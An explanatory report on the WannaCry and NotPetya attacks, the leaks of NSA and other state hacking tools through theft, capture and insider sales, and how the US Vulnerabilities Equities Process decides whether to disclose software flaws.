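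NotPetya could destroy a fully patched computer by using a stolen password. Suppose a firm has a hundred fully patched computers, and one in the accounts department runs M.E.Doc. The poisoned update arrives through M.E.Doc's normal update system and needs no flaw in Windows, so no Windows patch can stop it. A technician who looks after the whole network logged in to that computer earlier in the day, and the technician's password is still in its memory. NotPetya reads the password, logs in to the other 99 computers as the technician, and uses Windows' ordinary remote administration tools to start a copy of itself on each. The patched computers accept these commands because the technician's account is authorized to give them.

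The leaked exploits made NotPetya's use of stolen passwords more dangerous in networks with some unpatched machines. If the first infected computer held no useful password, NotPetya could use EternalBlue to enter an unpatched neighbour and search there. A password found on that one machine could then give it access to the rest of the network, including patched computers.

### Counting NotPetya's victims

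NotPetya was much more geographically concentrated than WannaCry. A day after it began, the security company ESET estimated that 80% of infections were in Ukraine and 9% in Germany. The attack disrupted banks, ministries, Kyiv's airport and metro, and the radiation monitoring system at Chernobyl. More than 1,500 people and organizations reported losses to the Ukrainian police.

Microsoft first counted more than 12,500 machines affected by NotPetya in Ukraine and others in 64 more countries. That count must have been far too low, because the chairman of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, later said that his firm alone had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, though it may have rebuilt some of them as a precaution. NotPetya spread from the Ukrainian offices of firms like Maersk to the rest of the world through their internal networks.

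The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. Company accounts show that the losses were at least in the billions. Merck, the drug maker, put its losses at about $870 million, FedEx reported about $400 million, mostly at its European subsidiary TNT, and Maersk estimated up to $300 million. NotPetya probably hit fewer computers than WannaCry but did more damage because it brought down entire company networks at once and left victims no way to decrypt their data.

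### The governments behind the attacks

The United States and the United Kingdom attribute WannaCry to North Korea. The first public clue was a function in the February variant that disguises the malware's messages as ordinary encrypted web traffic. Earlier software linked to Lazarus, a group that outsiders had tied to North Korea, contained the same function. Kryptos Logic pointed out that another programmer could have copied it from the older software. The FBI later found better evidence by tracing email accounts, servers and internet addresses that the makers of WannaCry shared with those behind the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. In 2018 US prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who they say worked for a North Korean front company. North Korea denies involvement, and no court has tested the evidence.

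The two governments blame Russian military intelligence, the GRU, for NotPetya. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six GRU officers over this and other attacks. Russia also denies responsibility and notes that NotPetya damaged Russian companies.

If these attributions are right, two states used a tool that a third had built and lost, both within eleven weeks of its leak. Both attacks were plainly crimes under American law, but that did little to prevent them. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Shields (2018) alleges that Park's offences ran from September 2014 to at least August 2017, well after WannaCry had made the group one of the most wanted in the world. People who attack on their government's orders have little reason to fear a foreign court, because that government will not hand them over. A law against writing such tools might deter a student in Ohio, but it did not deter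 the people who made the most damaging use of the leak.

How much the leak added to Russia's abilities is less clear than how much it added to North Korea's. Whoever planted the backdoor in M.E.Doc was already very capable. And if the Shadow Brokers were Russian, Russia had the tools before anyone published them. Publication would then have given the GRU cover rather than new abilities, since by June 2017 anybody could have been using EternalBlue.

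### What would have prevented the damage

Without the leak, WannaCry would almost certainly not have spread on anything like this scale. The group already had the ransomware in February, but without EternalBlue it remained one minor program among many. After the group added the exploit, the ransomware spread around the world in hours. Kryptos Logic, which monitors botnets (networks of computers under criminal control), found that WannaCry had reached a scale in 48 hours that some botnets had taken years to reach.

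Without the leaked exploits, NotPetya would still have reached the same Ukrainian firms through the M.E.Doc update, and stolen passwords would have let it spread through many of their networks. The exploits presumably made the attack worse, but the public evidence does not show by how much, and NotPetya might have done anywhere from half the damage to nearly all of it without them.

The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw because it had learned of the theft. Without the theft, it would presumably have kept the flaw secret, so Microsoft would not have patched it in March 2017. Windows users would have been safe from WannaCry only as long as nobody else found the flaw or caught the NSA using it.

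If earlier disclosure had led to a patch in 2012, most computers bought over the next five years would have come with it installed. Some machines would have stayed unpatched for a long time. WannaCry was still scanning for vulnerable machines at the end of 2017, after newspapers around the world had told people to patch. But a worm spreads much more slowly when one machine in a thousand is vulnerable than when one in ten is.

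Criminals could still have studied a 2012 patch and written their own exploit, but a later case suggests that this takes time. In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, another Windows flaw that a worm could exploit, after the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, reported it. Nobody published a working exploit until September, and no worm comparable to WannaCry followed. This is the closest thing to a test of early disclosure by an intelligence agency, but one case cannot prove much, and the memory of WannaCry may have led administrators to patch sooner.

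Full patching would have stopped WannaCry too. Every NHS organization it infected had Windows machines that were unpatched or too old to receive patches. The audit office found that most infected devices ran Windows 7, and that the NHS's technology body had sent trusts alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April. Nobody checked whether the trusts had complied. The same body had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all had failed. Better firewall settings would have protected even the unpatched machines.

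Most of the failure to patch was ordinary neglect, and some of it was fixed over the weekend. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches. MRI scanners and other equipment were harder to fix because they often had Windows XP built in, and hospitals had to wait for the manufacturer to update them. But Windows XP's role in WannaCry has been exaggerated. It ran on about 5% of NHS machines, and researchers who tried to infect XP computers through the exploit mostly crashed them. The security company Kaspersky found that 98% of the infected computers it saw worldwide ran Windows 7.

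Full patching would have done less against NotPetya than against WannaCry. It would have stopped NotPetya from spreading through EternalBlue and EternalRomance, but not through stolen administrator credentials. Firms would also have needed to restrict which computers their administrators logged in to. Neither measure would have protected the first machine, because the malware came in an M.E.Doc update, which the machine's owner intended it to accept.

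The outcome could have been much worse. If the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue in January 2017 instead of offering the Windows tools for sale, there would have been no patch, and Kryptos Logic thought the same worm would have done far more harm then. Hutchins also might not have looked at WannaCry on the first afternoon. The company believed that infections could have reached tens of millions without the registered address. Ghafur and colleagues calculated that English hospitals would have lost £35 million of activity if WannaCry had infected every trust as badly as it did the 34. The policy decision to warn Microsoft and a mistake by WannaCry's developers with the web address both limited the damage.

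### Reuse after June 2017

EternalRocks, a worm that researchers identified in May 2017, used seven of the leaked NSA tools, while WannaCry used two. It had no kill switch, and it waited 24 hours on each machine before downloading most of its code, which made it harder to catch. But it carried no payload and did little harm. By September, Retefe, a program that steals from bank accounts, was also using EternalBlue. In February 2018, a RiskSense researcher adapted three other exploits from the leak to work on every version of Windows since 2000 and added them to a free toolkit for security testers.

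WannaCry also kept spreading. By December 2017 the registered address had stopped about 900 million attempts, many of them repeated attempts on the same neglected networks, according to Kryptos Logic's year-end review, also titled *WannaCry* (2017). Kryptos Logic's *Introducing Telltale and Addressing the Lingering Wannacry Threat* (2018) lists outbreaks at Boeing, Honda and state agencies in Connecticut. In August 2018 a variant infected 10,000 machines at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, which had to close several factories briefly.

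One famous attack was wrongly attributed to EternalBlue. In May 2019 ransomware froze thousands of the city of Baltimore's computers and held up house sales and water bills. The New York Times reported that the attackers had used EternalBlue, and local politicians blamed the NSA. Nicole Perlroth, one of the two reporters, wrote in a 2021 book that EternalBlue had not been responsible. The security consultant Robert Graham had argued at the time that the city would have been at fault even if it had been, because the patch was by then more than two years old.

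## Other routes by which state exploits have escaped

The source of the EternalBlue leak is unknown, so that case alone cannot show whether the NSA was unlucky or had a problem common to agencies that keep exploits. Other losses are better documented. Chinese groups copied American tools that they probably captured during attacks. A CIA engineer gave a collection of files to WikiLeaks, and the head of a contractor sold exploits to a Russian broker. An iPhone hacking kit, possibly American, passed from user to user until criminals had it.

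### Tools captured during attacks

An agency that attacks a computer over a network has to send its exploit to that computer. If a ministry records all the traffic on its network, and a spy who already controls one of its machines uses EternalRomance to break into another, the recording will contain every message the exploit sent. A skilled analyst can work out what those messages did to the second machine and write a new program that sends similar ones, even though the recording does not contain the original program.

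A Chinese group called Buckeye, or APT3, probably obtained NSA-linked tools by a route other than the Shadow Brokers leak. *Buckeye*, a May 2019 report by the security company Symantec, dates the group's first known use of the tools to 31 March 2016, in an attack on a target in Hong Kong. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The Shadow Brokers did not publish the tools until more than a year later.

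According to Symantec's report, Buckeye used a program that Symantec calls Bemstour, which exploited CVE-2017-0143, the flaw behind EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, and then installed a version of DoublePulsar, the NSA's backdoor. Some summaries of the finding, such as Tom's Hardware's *The NSA May Have Leaked Its Own Exploit Tools to China*, say instead that Buckeye used EternalBlue, which exploits a different flaw in the same file-sharing software.

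CVE-2017-0143 let an attacker overwrite parts of a computer's memory, but the attacker also had to know where in memory to write. The NSA's exploits used other flaws to get this information. Buckeye found a different flaw for the same purpose, a zero-day that Microsoft patched only in March 2019, after Symantec reported it.

That extra flaw is one reason to think Buckeye never had the NSA's own program. In *UPSynergy*, an analysis for the security company Check Point, Lechtik and Grossman (2019) point out that EternalSynergy already worked on newer versions of Windows, so a group that had it would not have needed to find another way in. They also found what look like leftovers from recorded network traffic in Bemstour. File-sharing sessions normally have their own identification numbers, but Bemstour contained fixed ones in a narrow range, along with fragments of messages that it never sent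 and what seemed to be the name of a computer on somebody's network.

Even if Buckeye found CVE-2017-0143 independently, that would not explain how it got DoublePulsar, whose code it seems to have reused unchanged inside a wrapper. The exploit has to send the backdoor to the target, so a recording of an attack's network traffic could have supplied both. Buckeye's copy of DoublePulsar was newer than the one the Shadow Brokers published and had code for later versions of Windows, so it probably did not come from the same files. Symantec thought the technical evidence supported the other explanations, a poorly secured NSA server or a rogue insider, less well.

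A former NSA employee had feared that a target would catch EternalBlue and turn it against the United States. Buckeye seems to have caught a closely related exploit, though the targets Symantec lists for the group's Bemstour tool were in Asia and Europe. Buckeye's version improved on the original in some respects. Lechtik and Grossman counted three deliberate memory overwrites in it, against 24 in EternalRomance, although it was slightly more likely to crash the target.

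Under Nicholas Weaver's rule, the NSA must disclose a zero-day once it knows an adversary has it. The rule would have required disclosure of CVE-2017-0143 as early as spring 2016, if the agency knew that Buckeye had an exploit for it. Nothing public shows that the agency knew. Buckeye's other known tools disappeared in mid-2017, but somebody used Bemstour, which Buckeye had made, until at least September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether the user was Buckeye or an associated group.

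The evidence of copying is stronger in a case involving APT31, another Chinese group. Lockheed Martin, the American arms maker, caught an exploit and reported it to Microsoft, which patched the flaw it used in March 2017 and attributed the exploit to APT31. The exploit was designed for use after a break-in. An intruder who tricks an accountant into opening a file, for example, has only the accountant's permissions on that computer, and the exploit removed this limit.

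For *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) searched for other programs that contained an unusual table from Jian, their name for APT31's exploit. The matches were among the files the Shadow Brokers had published. One was EpMe, an NSA-linked exploit from 2013 for the same flaw. Jian and EpMe arranged their data in memory identically and used the same arbitrary values, including a two-character text string that means nothing in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

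Two programs this similar cannot have separate origins, but either group could have copied the other. Jian's mistakes are fairly strong evidence that APT31 did the copying, and its programmers seem to have only partly understood the code. Jian has special instructions for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. EpMe has them too, because it shared code with another exploit in the collection that did work on Windows 2000. A message left in Jian for its programmers also calls the flaw an "overflow", which it is not.

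The core of Jian dates from October 2014, more than two years before the Shadow Brokers published EpMe. Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the actual program files, in both 32-bit and 64-bit Windows versions. The group may have captured them when the NSA attacked a Chinese target, or on a third party's network that both countries were spying on. It may also have stolen them by breaking into the NSA's own attack servers. Each use of an exploit like EpMe puts a copy on the victim's computer, where others could capture it. A single computer would normally need only one of the two versions, so APT31 either made more than one capture or found a place where the NSA kept both.

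Lockheed Martin's part in the discovery suggests that APT31 used Jian against an American target, possibly a weapons manufacturer. If so, a foreign state took a tool that the NSA had kept secret for American security and used it against an American organization.

### The CIA files that WikiLeaks published

WikiLeaks began releasing Vault 7, a series of files from the CIA's hacking division, on 7 March 2017, a week before Microsoft patched the EternalBlue flaw. The first batch contained 7,818 web pages and 943 attachments. The files dated from 2013 to 2016 and described ways to break into iPhones, Android phones, Windows computers and smart televisions. The CIA later found that the release had compromised 91 of the more than 500 hacking tools it was using in 2016.

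Officials said they had known of the CIA breach since late 2016, and two of them told reporters that contractors were the likely source. Prosecutors instead charged Joshua Schulte, who had worked directly for the CIA as a software engineer. A jury convicted him of the leak in July 2022, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison in February 2024.

Vault 7 has had a much smaller known effect than the Shadow Brokers' release, partly because WikiLeaks withheld source code. Most of what it published in 2017 was manuals and internal notes. It said it would postpone releasing the source code of the weapons until people had agreed on how to analyse and disarm them. It did publish 676 source files for Marble, a program that disguises who wrote a piece of malware but does not break into systems. A criminal who wanted to use a Vault 7 technique usually had to build the tool from its description,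 whereas the Shadow Brokers' files included ready-to-run exploits.

The CIA had no control over whether the public got manuals or working code. That was up to whoever held the files, and five weeks later the Shadow Brokers chose to release working code.

### The executive who sold exploits to a Russian broker

Governments buy many of their exploits from contractors, whose employees can sell them to others. Peter Williams, who had once worked for an Australian intelligence agency, had been selling exploits from the contractor Trenchant to a Russian company for more than two years when Trenchant made him general manager in October 2024. Trenchant is a subsidiary of the American arms company L3Harris, which formed it in 2018 by merging two Australian firms. Williams had joined one of those firms in 2016.

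*The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an article by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, summarizes court papers describing how Williams took the tools. Trenchant kept them on a network with no internet connection so that outside hackers could not reach them. Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all of the network's data, including the tools, as well as its activity logs. He copied what he wanted onto a portable device and carried the device out of the building.

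In April 2022 Williams, using the name John Taylor, contacted Operation Zero, a broker that buys exploits from the people who write or steal them and resells them. The Russian government is among its customers. According to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris exec pleads guilty to selling zero-day exploits to Russian broker*, a prosecutor pointed out at the plea hearing that Operation Zero advertises that its end users are in "non-NATO" countries. SC Media, a security news site, reports that the broker has offered up to $20 million for exploits against phones.

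Williams sold the broker eight exploit components over three years, the first for $240,000 and the second for $2 million. The contracts also promised him further payments for support, such as updating a component to get around a software maker's patch. The deals were worth more than $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million. He had no ordinary need for the money, since Trenchant paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period.

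In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that some of its code had reached a foreign broker. The company opened an internal investigation and assigned Williams to supervise the person conducting it. Early in 2025 it suspended and later fired one of his subordinates, a developer it suspected of stealing exploits for the Chrome browser. The developer said he had worked only on iPhones and had no access to the Chrome exploits. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while the developer took the blame for Williams's thefts.

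Williams kept selling during the investigation, even after he learned that a broker in South Korea was offering some of the same code. In June 2025 he agreed to sell an eighth component for $500,000. When FBI agents interviewed him on 2 July, he described the most likely way for an insider to get code off the secure network, which was the method he had used. In August the agents confronted him with his contracts and payment records, and he confessed.

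A judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million. On the same day, the US government sanctioned the broker Operation Zero and its founder, Sergey Zelenyuk. The government alleges that Operation Zero resold stolen tools to at least one unauthorized user, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*, but it has not publicly named the buyer or described the tools.

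Williams, who ran Trenchant, stole the tools and was charged with theft of trade secrets. His lawyer told the court that the tools were not classified and that Trenchant could have sold them to anyone without the government's permission. The Justice Department says they were meant only for the US government and selected allies. Both could be true if the restriction came from Trenchant's own policy or its contracts. In that case, the public was relying on a company's business practices to keep dangerous exploits away from hostile states.

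### An iPhone kit with three known users

Coruna is a collection of 23 iPhone exploits, organized into five chains. A chain is a sequence of exploits that together get an attacker through the iPhone's several layers of protection. In Coruna, the first exploit takes control of the web browser when the victim opens a malicious page. Others then escape the restricted area in which the browser runs and take over the core of the operating system, iOS. The five chains cover different iOS versions released from September 2019 to December 2023.

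Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced an iPhone exploit kit through three users during 2025. In February, Google captured parts of an exploit chain used by a customer of an unnamed surveillance company. In the summer, it found the same kit hidden on many Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using it to attack selected iPhone users from one area. By the end of the year, a Chinese criminal group had put the kit on many fake finance and cryptocurrency sites to attack anyone who visited with a vulnerable iPhone.

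The criminals' payload searched phones for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account". Its internal messages were in Chinese, while the comments in the exploits were in fluent English. The thieves, or someone working for them, had apparently attached a new payload to exploits that somebody else had written. They also carelessly put a test version of the kit online, which let Google read the exploits' original code names.

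Apple had fixed the browser flaw in the newest chain in January 2024, so the attacks Google saw in 2025 worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them. Google did not find out how the Coruna kit had passed from one group to another, but it suspected an active market in "second hand" zero-days. It made no claim about who had built the kit.

The claim that the kit is American comes from others. *Coruna Exploit* (2026), by iVerify, which sells phone security, says the United States "very likely" built it, although the document's opening summary states this as fact. Rocky Cole, iVerify's co-founder, was more careful in Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says*, calling an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". iVerify bases its view on similarities between Coruna and earlier tools that researchers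 have linked to the US government.

Two former L3Harris employees then told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Both knew about the company's iPhone tools and spoke anonymously. Kaspersky (2026) added that the kernel exploits in Coruna had the same author as those in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign it had exposed in 2023. Russian officials blamed the NSA for Triangulation, but the Russian government is not a neutral source, and the shared authorship does not identify the author.

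Trenchant is a plausible source, mostly because of the former employees. The English comments are weak evidence, since a programmer in London or Sydney could have written them as easily as one in Washington.

Williams, who ran Trenchant, sold its exploits to a Russian broker before a suspected Russian group used Coruna in Ukraine, but no public evidence confirms that the sale and the kit are connected. Prosecutors have never said which products his components attacked. The internal investigation concerned Chrome exploits, at least in part, and Coruna attacks iPhones. Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit*, a commentary on TechCrunch's report, notes that the report mentions the Williams case but leaves open how Coruna leaked. A customer of the surveillance company could also have passed the kit on. If that company was Trenchant, a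 government that had bought the kit legitimately may have been behind the use Google saw in February 2025.

### Losses that stay hidden

These leaks are weak evidence of how often state tools escape, because they include only the leaks somebody noticed, and outsiders usually can't count the tools that agencies have kept safe. Two agencies with three known leaks each would look the same in the public record even if one had owned 20 tools and the other 2,000. The CIA's figure of 91 compromised tools out of more than 500 is unusual in including a total, but it measures the damage from one theft, not how often thefts happen.

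Leaks can also stay hidden. Symantec and Check Point recognized the NSA's work in Chinese tools because the Shadow Brokers had published the originals. Without that publication, researchers would probably still think Jian was a Chinese invention. The matching NSA file had been public for almost four years before Itkin and Cohen connected it to Jian. If some group is now using a captured American exploit that nobody has published, researchers who find it will most likely assume the group wrote it.

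The known cases may also involve fewer separate failures than they seem to. If Williams was the source of Coruna, those two cases are one leak. If APT31 got EpMe by breaking into an NSA server, the Shadow Brokers may have got their files from the same server. The six cases, including EternalBlue, could therefore be only four separate failures. All the exploits are also American or possibly American. That may reflect the size of the American programme and how closely researchers have studied its leaked files, rather than worse security than in Russia or China.

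Four separate failures are a small number, but enough to show that the EternalBlue leak was not a freak accident. Two agencies and a contractor lost tools in ways that got past quite different safeguards. Disconnecting a network from the internet stops hackers from reaching it, but it did not stop an executive from taking tools out on a portable drive. Tighter control of staff would not have kept EternalRomance from Buckeye if the group captured it during an attack.

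The cases do not settle whether contractors are riskier than agencies. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, thinks agencies are arguably less likely to leak, but defends using contractors because the FBI and many smaller agencies need exploits, cannot develop them all, and cannot expect the NSA to share tools it wants to save for important targets. This is a reasonable explanation of why governments buy exploits, but it also means that an exemption for the state will in practice cover private companies, each with its own staff, networks and customers through which the tools could escape.

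The route a tool takes also affects who gets it first. Buckeye and APT31 needed skill to reuse what they had captured, and they had good reason to keep quiet, since publicity would have led to a patch. The Shadow Brokers gave EternalBlue to everyone at once. A tool that is sold goes first to a few rich buyers and can then spread to poorer ones, as Coruna seems to have done within a year. When a tool leaks quietly, the agency that lost it can still warn the software's maker before criminals get the tool, but only if the agency finds out in time and is willing to give it up.

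## How the United States decides whether to disclose a vulnerability

In the United States, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) requires an agency that finds a zero-day to submit it to a board of ten departments and agencies, which decides whether to keep it secret or disclose it. "Equity" is Washington jargon for an agency's stake in a decision. The VEP is an administrative policy, so a president can change it without Congress's approval.

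### A secret policy and its slow start

In January 2008 President George W. Bush signed a secret directive that called for a plan to defend American computer systems. Officials spent the next two years working out what agencies should do with the vulnerabilities they found, and their policy took effect on 16 February 2010. According to a censored copy, the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), they wrote the policy because several agencies had their own rules for handling vulnerabilities but the government had no common ones.

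The policy applied to all agencies and their contractors. It covered commercial software, software the government had written for itself, and the control systems that run power stations and factories. Experts from the interested agencies were to discuss each vulnerability and make a recommendation to a board of senior officials, who would settle disagreements by majority vote. The NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which protected American systems, kept the records and organized the discussions. The policy required the directorate to stay neutral, although the NSA was probably the government's largest user of zero-days.

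Most agencies ignored the policy for its first few years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, explains in Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that only the NSA reviewed vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2013. It reviewed those it had found itself, and its decisions did not reach the National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and defence policy.

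That changed after Heartbleed, a flaw in free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Researchers announced it in April 2014, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known of it for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, denied this. To support its denial, the ODNI revealed that the government had a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability, and that the process was "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". The ODNI did not mention that most agencies had failed to use it. Later that month, Daniel wrote in a White House post that the administration had reinvigorated the process.

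The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the policy under the Freedom of Information Act. The government released a heavily censored copy in September 2015 and a fuller one in January 2016. Civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part in the decisions, without outside supervision. The policy called for an annual report but did not require that it go to Congress or the public.

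On 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry, Rob Joyce published a new charter, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). It prioritizes the public's interest in cybersecurity. Agencies should disclose a vulnerability unless there is a "demonstrable" and overriding interest in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

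### The charter, step by step

Suppose the FBI finds a vulnerability in a popular home router while investigating a fraud. It first has to check whether the vulnerability qualifies for review. The charter covers vulnerabilities that are newly discovered (after 16 February 2010) and not publicly known. The board does not review the flaw if the router's maker already knows about it or someone has described it publicly.

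The FBI then sends a description of the flaw to the secretariat, which is still at the NSA, and recommends either disclosure or retention. The secretariat has one business day to inform the other agencies. Those with a stake in the matter have five business days to say whether they agree with the FBI. If the FBI wants to keep the vulnerability secret and the Commerce Department wants to tell the maker, the two discuss it with the secretariat within seven business days. If they can't agree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and can meet sooner in an emergency.

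The board's members are the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the CIA, the ODNI and the White House budget office. Some of them have reasons both to disclose a vulnerability and to keep it secret. The Justice Department prosecutes hackers, but it also includes the FBI, which breaks into suspects' computers. The Defense Department represents the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, but it also runs huge networks that foreign spies attack.

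The charter lists four groups of considerations, the longest of which is about defence. Members must consider how widely the product is used, what access an attacker would need, how much harm the flaw could do, and how likely others are to discover it or obtain it another way. They must also estimate whether the maker would produce a patch and how many owners would install it.

The second group concerns the vulnerability's value for intelligence, military operations and police work. An agency that wants to keep the flaw secret has to consider whether it could get the same results by other means. Members also ask whether disclosure would reveal how the agencies operate. The last two groups are much shorter, and cover the damage to relations with industry and with other countries if it came out that the government knew about the flaw.

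The charter assigns no weights to these factors. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that no reliable formula exists. Even Microsoft finds it hard to judge the risk from a flaw in its own products, because other companies build its code into medical devices and banking machines without telling Microsoft how many such machines there are. Board members know less than Microsoft about where the code is used, so their estimates of the harm to the public must often be rough.

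If the members can't agree, they vote, and the majority's choice stands unless an agency on the losing side contests it. A contested decision goes to the National Security Council.

If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the FBI has to inform the router's maker, within seven business days where possible. It should then follow up to see whether the maker is fixing the flaw. If the board decides to keep the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year until it chooses to disclose the flaw or the flaw becomes known or patched. If an agency learns in the meantime that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting the flaw, it has to notify the secretariat, and members then have one business day to reconsider.

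The board also has options between disclosure and complete secrecy. It can limit how agencies use a vulnerability, or tell selected organizations how to protect themselves. It can also inform the maker by "indirect means", which the charter doesn't explain.

### What the board does not review

Governments also buy vulnerabilities, and a seller may insist on a confidentiality agreement. The board does not review vulnerabilities that come with such an agreement or that a foreign government has shared on similar terms. Agencies must still report these vulnerabilities to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have excluded.

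The exemption for purchases is hard to defend on security grounds. Zetter points out that a seller would want confidentiality if it hopes to sell the same zero-day to other customers. The exempt vulnerabilities are therefore among those that somebody else is most likely to have. The practical argument for the exemption is that without it, some sellers would sell only to rivals of the United States, and the government would not learn of the flaws. But agencies can also avoid review by buying a flaw on confidential terms when they could have looked for it themselves.

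Other exclusions are less troubling. Government researchers who find a flaw and intend to report it quickly do not have to submit it to the board. The charter also does not cover the misuse of a product's ordinary features, such as the Windows administration tools that NotPetya used.

The board reviews vulnerabilities, and the charter sets no rules for how an agency must store the exploits it builds. The DoublePulsar backdoor presumably would not have needed its own review, because it depended on a break-in that another program had already carried out. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process can prevent a leak by getting the flaw patched first, but once the board approves keeping a flaw secret, the agency's own security staff are responsible for preventing a leak.

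### Published results

In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Makers had fixed some of the rest before the NSA notified them, and the NSA had kept the others secret for national security reasons. That November, Reuters cited current and former officials as saying that the agency often used vulnerabilities in its own attacks before disclosing them.

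This makes the 91% figure much less reassuring. A vulnerability that the NSA used for four years and reported in the fifth would count as disclosed. So would the EternalBlue flaw, since the former officials say the NSA told Microsoft about it after more than five years of use and a theft.

The percentage of vulnerabilities disclosed also doesn't show how many the government holds at once. Suppose agencies submit 40 vulnerabilities a year and the board discloses 36, or 90%. If each of the other four stays secret for five years, the government will hold 20 after five years. Those 20 are likely to be more dangerous than average, because the traits that make a vulnerability useful to spies, such as affecting a widely used product and working without a password, also make it dangerous to the public.

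Congress began requiring figures on these decisions in a 2019 law, now in the U.S. Code as *Reports on intelligence community participation in vulnerabilities equities process of Federal Government*. Each year the ODNI must give the intelligence committees a classified report on how many vulnerabilities agencies submitted for review, how many they disclosed and how many they excluded. An unclassified appendix must state how many were disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched. A 2022 amendment requires the ODNI to publish the appendix.

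The first appendix to reach the public was the one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It reports 39 disclosures for fiscal 2023, which ended in September 2023. Agencies had newly submitted 29 of these vulnerabilities, and the board had reconsidered the other 10 after keeping them in earlier years. The number patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information, even though the charter expects the agency that discloses a flaw to follow up with the maker. When Zetter wrote about the appendix in early 2025, the ODNI had published none for any other year.

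The ten reconsidered vulnerabilities are evidence that the annual review sometimes changes a decision. They also show that the government had been holding at least ten zero-days from previous years. The appendix does not explain why the government disclosed them. If the board acted because adversaries had started using the flaws, it had waited too long. Agencies may instead have stopped needing the flaws, in which case the government gave up little by disclosing them.

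The public can't calculate a disclosure rate from the 39 disclosed vulnerabilities, because the total number the board considered is classified. Senator Ron Wyden published the appendix, and one of his aides complained that the public also doesn't know how often the agencies that attack computers outvote the ones that defend them.

### EternalBlue under the charter

The charter did not exist when the NSA was using EternalBlue, and the government has never published a decision on the flaw. The discussion below is therefore mostly inference from the dates and the former officials' account.

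The NSA started using the exploit in 2011 or early 2012. If it found the flaw after 16 February 2010, the original policy required it to submit the flaw for review. Submission was voluntary for flaws found earlier, though the policy expected agencies to submit those that posed "especially significant security risks". In either case, the NSA probably first decided whether to disclose the flaw during the years when it was the only agency reviewing vulnerabilities, so the departments responsible for hospitals, banks and the power grid most likely had no say.

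The revived board could have reviewed the flaw after 2014, but nobody has said publicly whether it did. The table applies the charter's considerations to the facts the board could have known then.

| Consideration | EternalBlue | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the product | Windows, on most of the world's office computers | Disclosure |
| Access an attacker needs | No password, but firewalls block many outsiders | Disclosure, on balance |
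| Prospects for a patch | Microsoft issues patches monthly, though many owners are slow to install them | Disclosure |
| Value to intelligence | Years of successful use | Retention |
| Other means | Related exploits for the same file-sharing software | Disclosure, weakly |
| Relations with industry and allies | Microsoft and friendly governments would object if they found out | Disclosure |

Most rows favour disclosure, but the board's members could reasonably have given the intelligence more weight than everything else. The related exploits are also a weak argument for disclosure. If Microsoft's engineers had gone through the old file-sharing code to fix one flaw, they might have found the others, and the NSA could have lost several tools by disclosing one. A board that included the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Department might well have voted for retention in 2014. The charter would have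 required other agencies to take part in the decision, but it would not have determined the outcome.

The deadlines matter more for the period after the theft. Suppose the NSA first learned on 7 January 2017, when the Shadow Brokers listed their Windows tools, that others had EternalBlue, and the board had treated this as an emergency. With one business day for the decision and seven for disclosure, Microsoft would have heard by about 20 January, nearly eight weeks before it released the patch. This timing fits what is publicly known about the patch. If the NSA already knew in August 2016, the same deadlines would have required a warning before the end of that month.

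But the theft might not have counted as an emergency, because the charter's one-day deadline applies when the government learns that someone else is exploiting a vulnerability. In January 2017 the NSA may have had evidence that someone else had the exploit but not that they had used it. A stricter rule would require immediate review after any confirmed or suspected theft. It would have done the NSA little harm in this case, because the tool had already lost much of its value.

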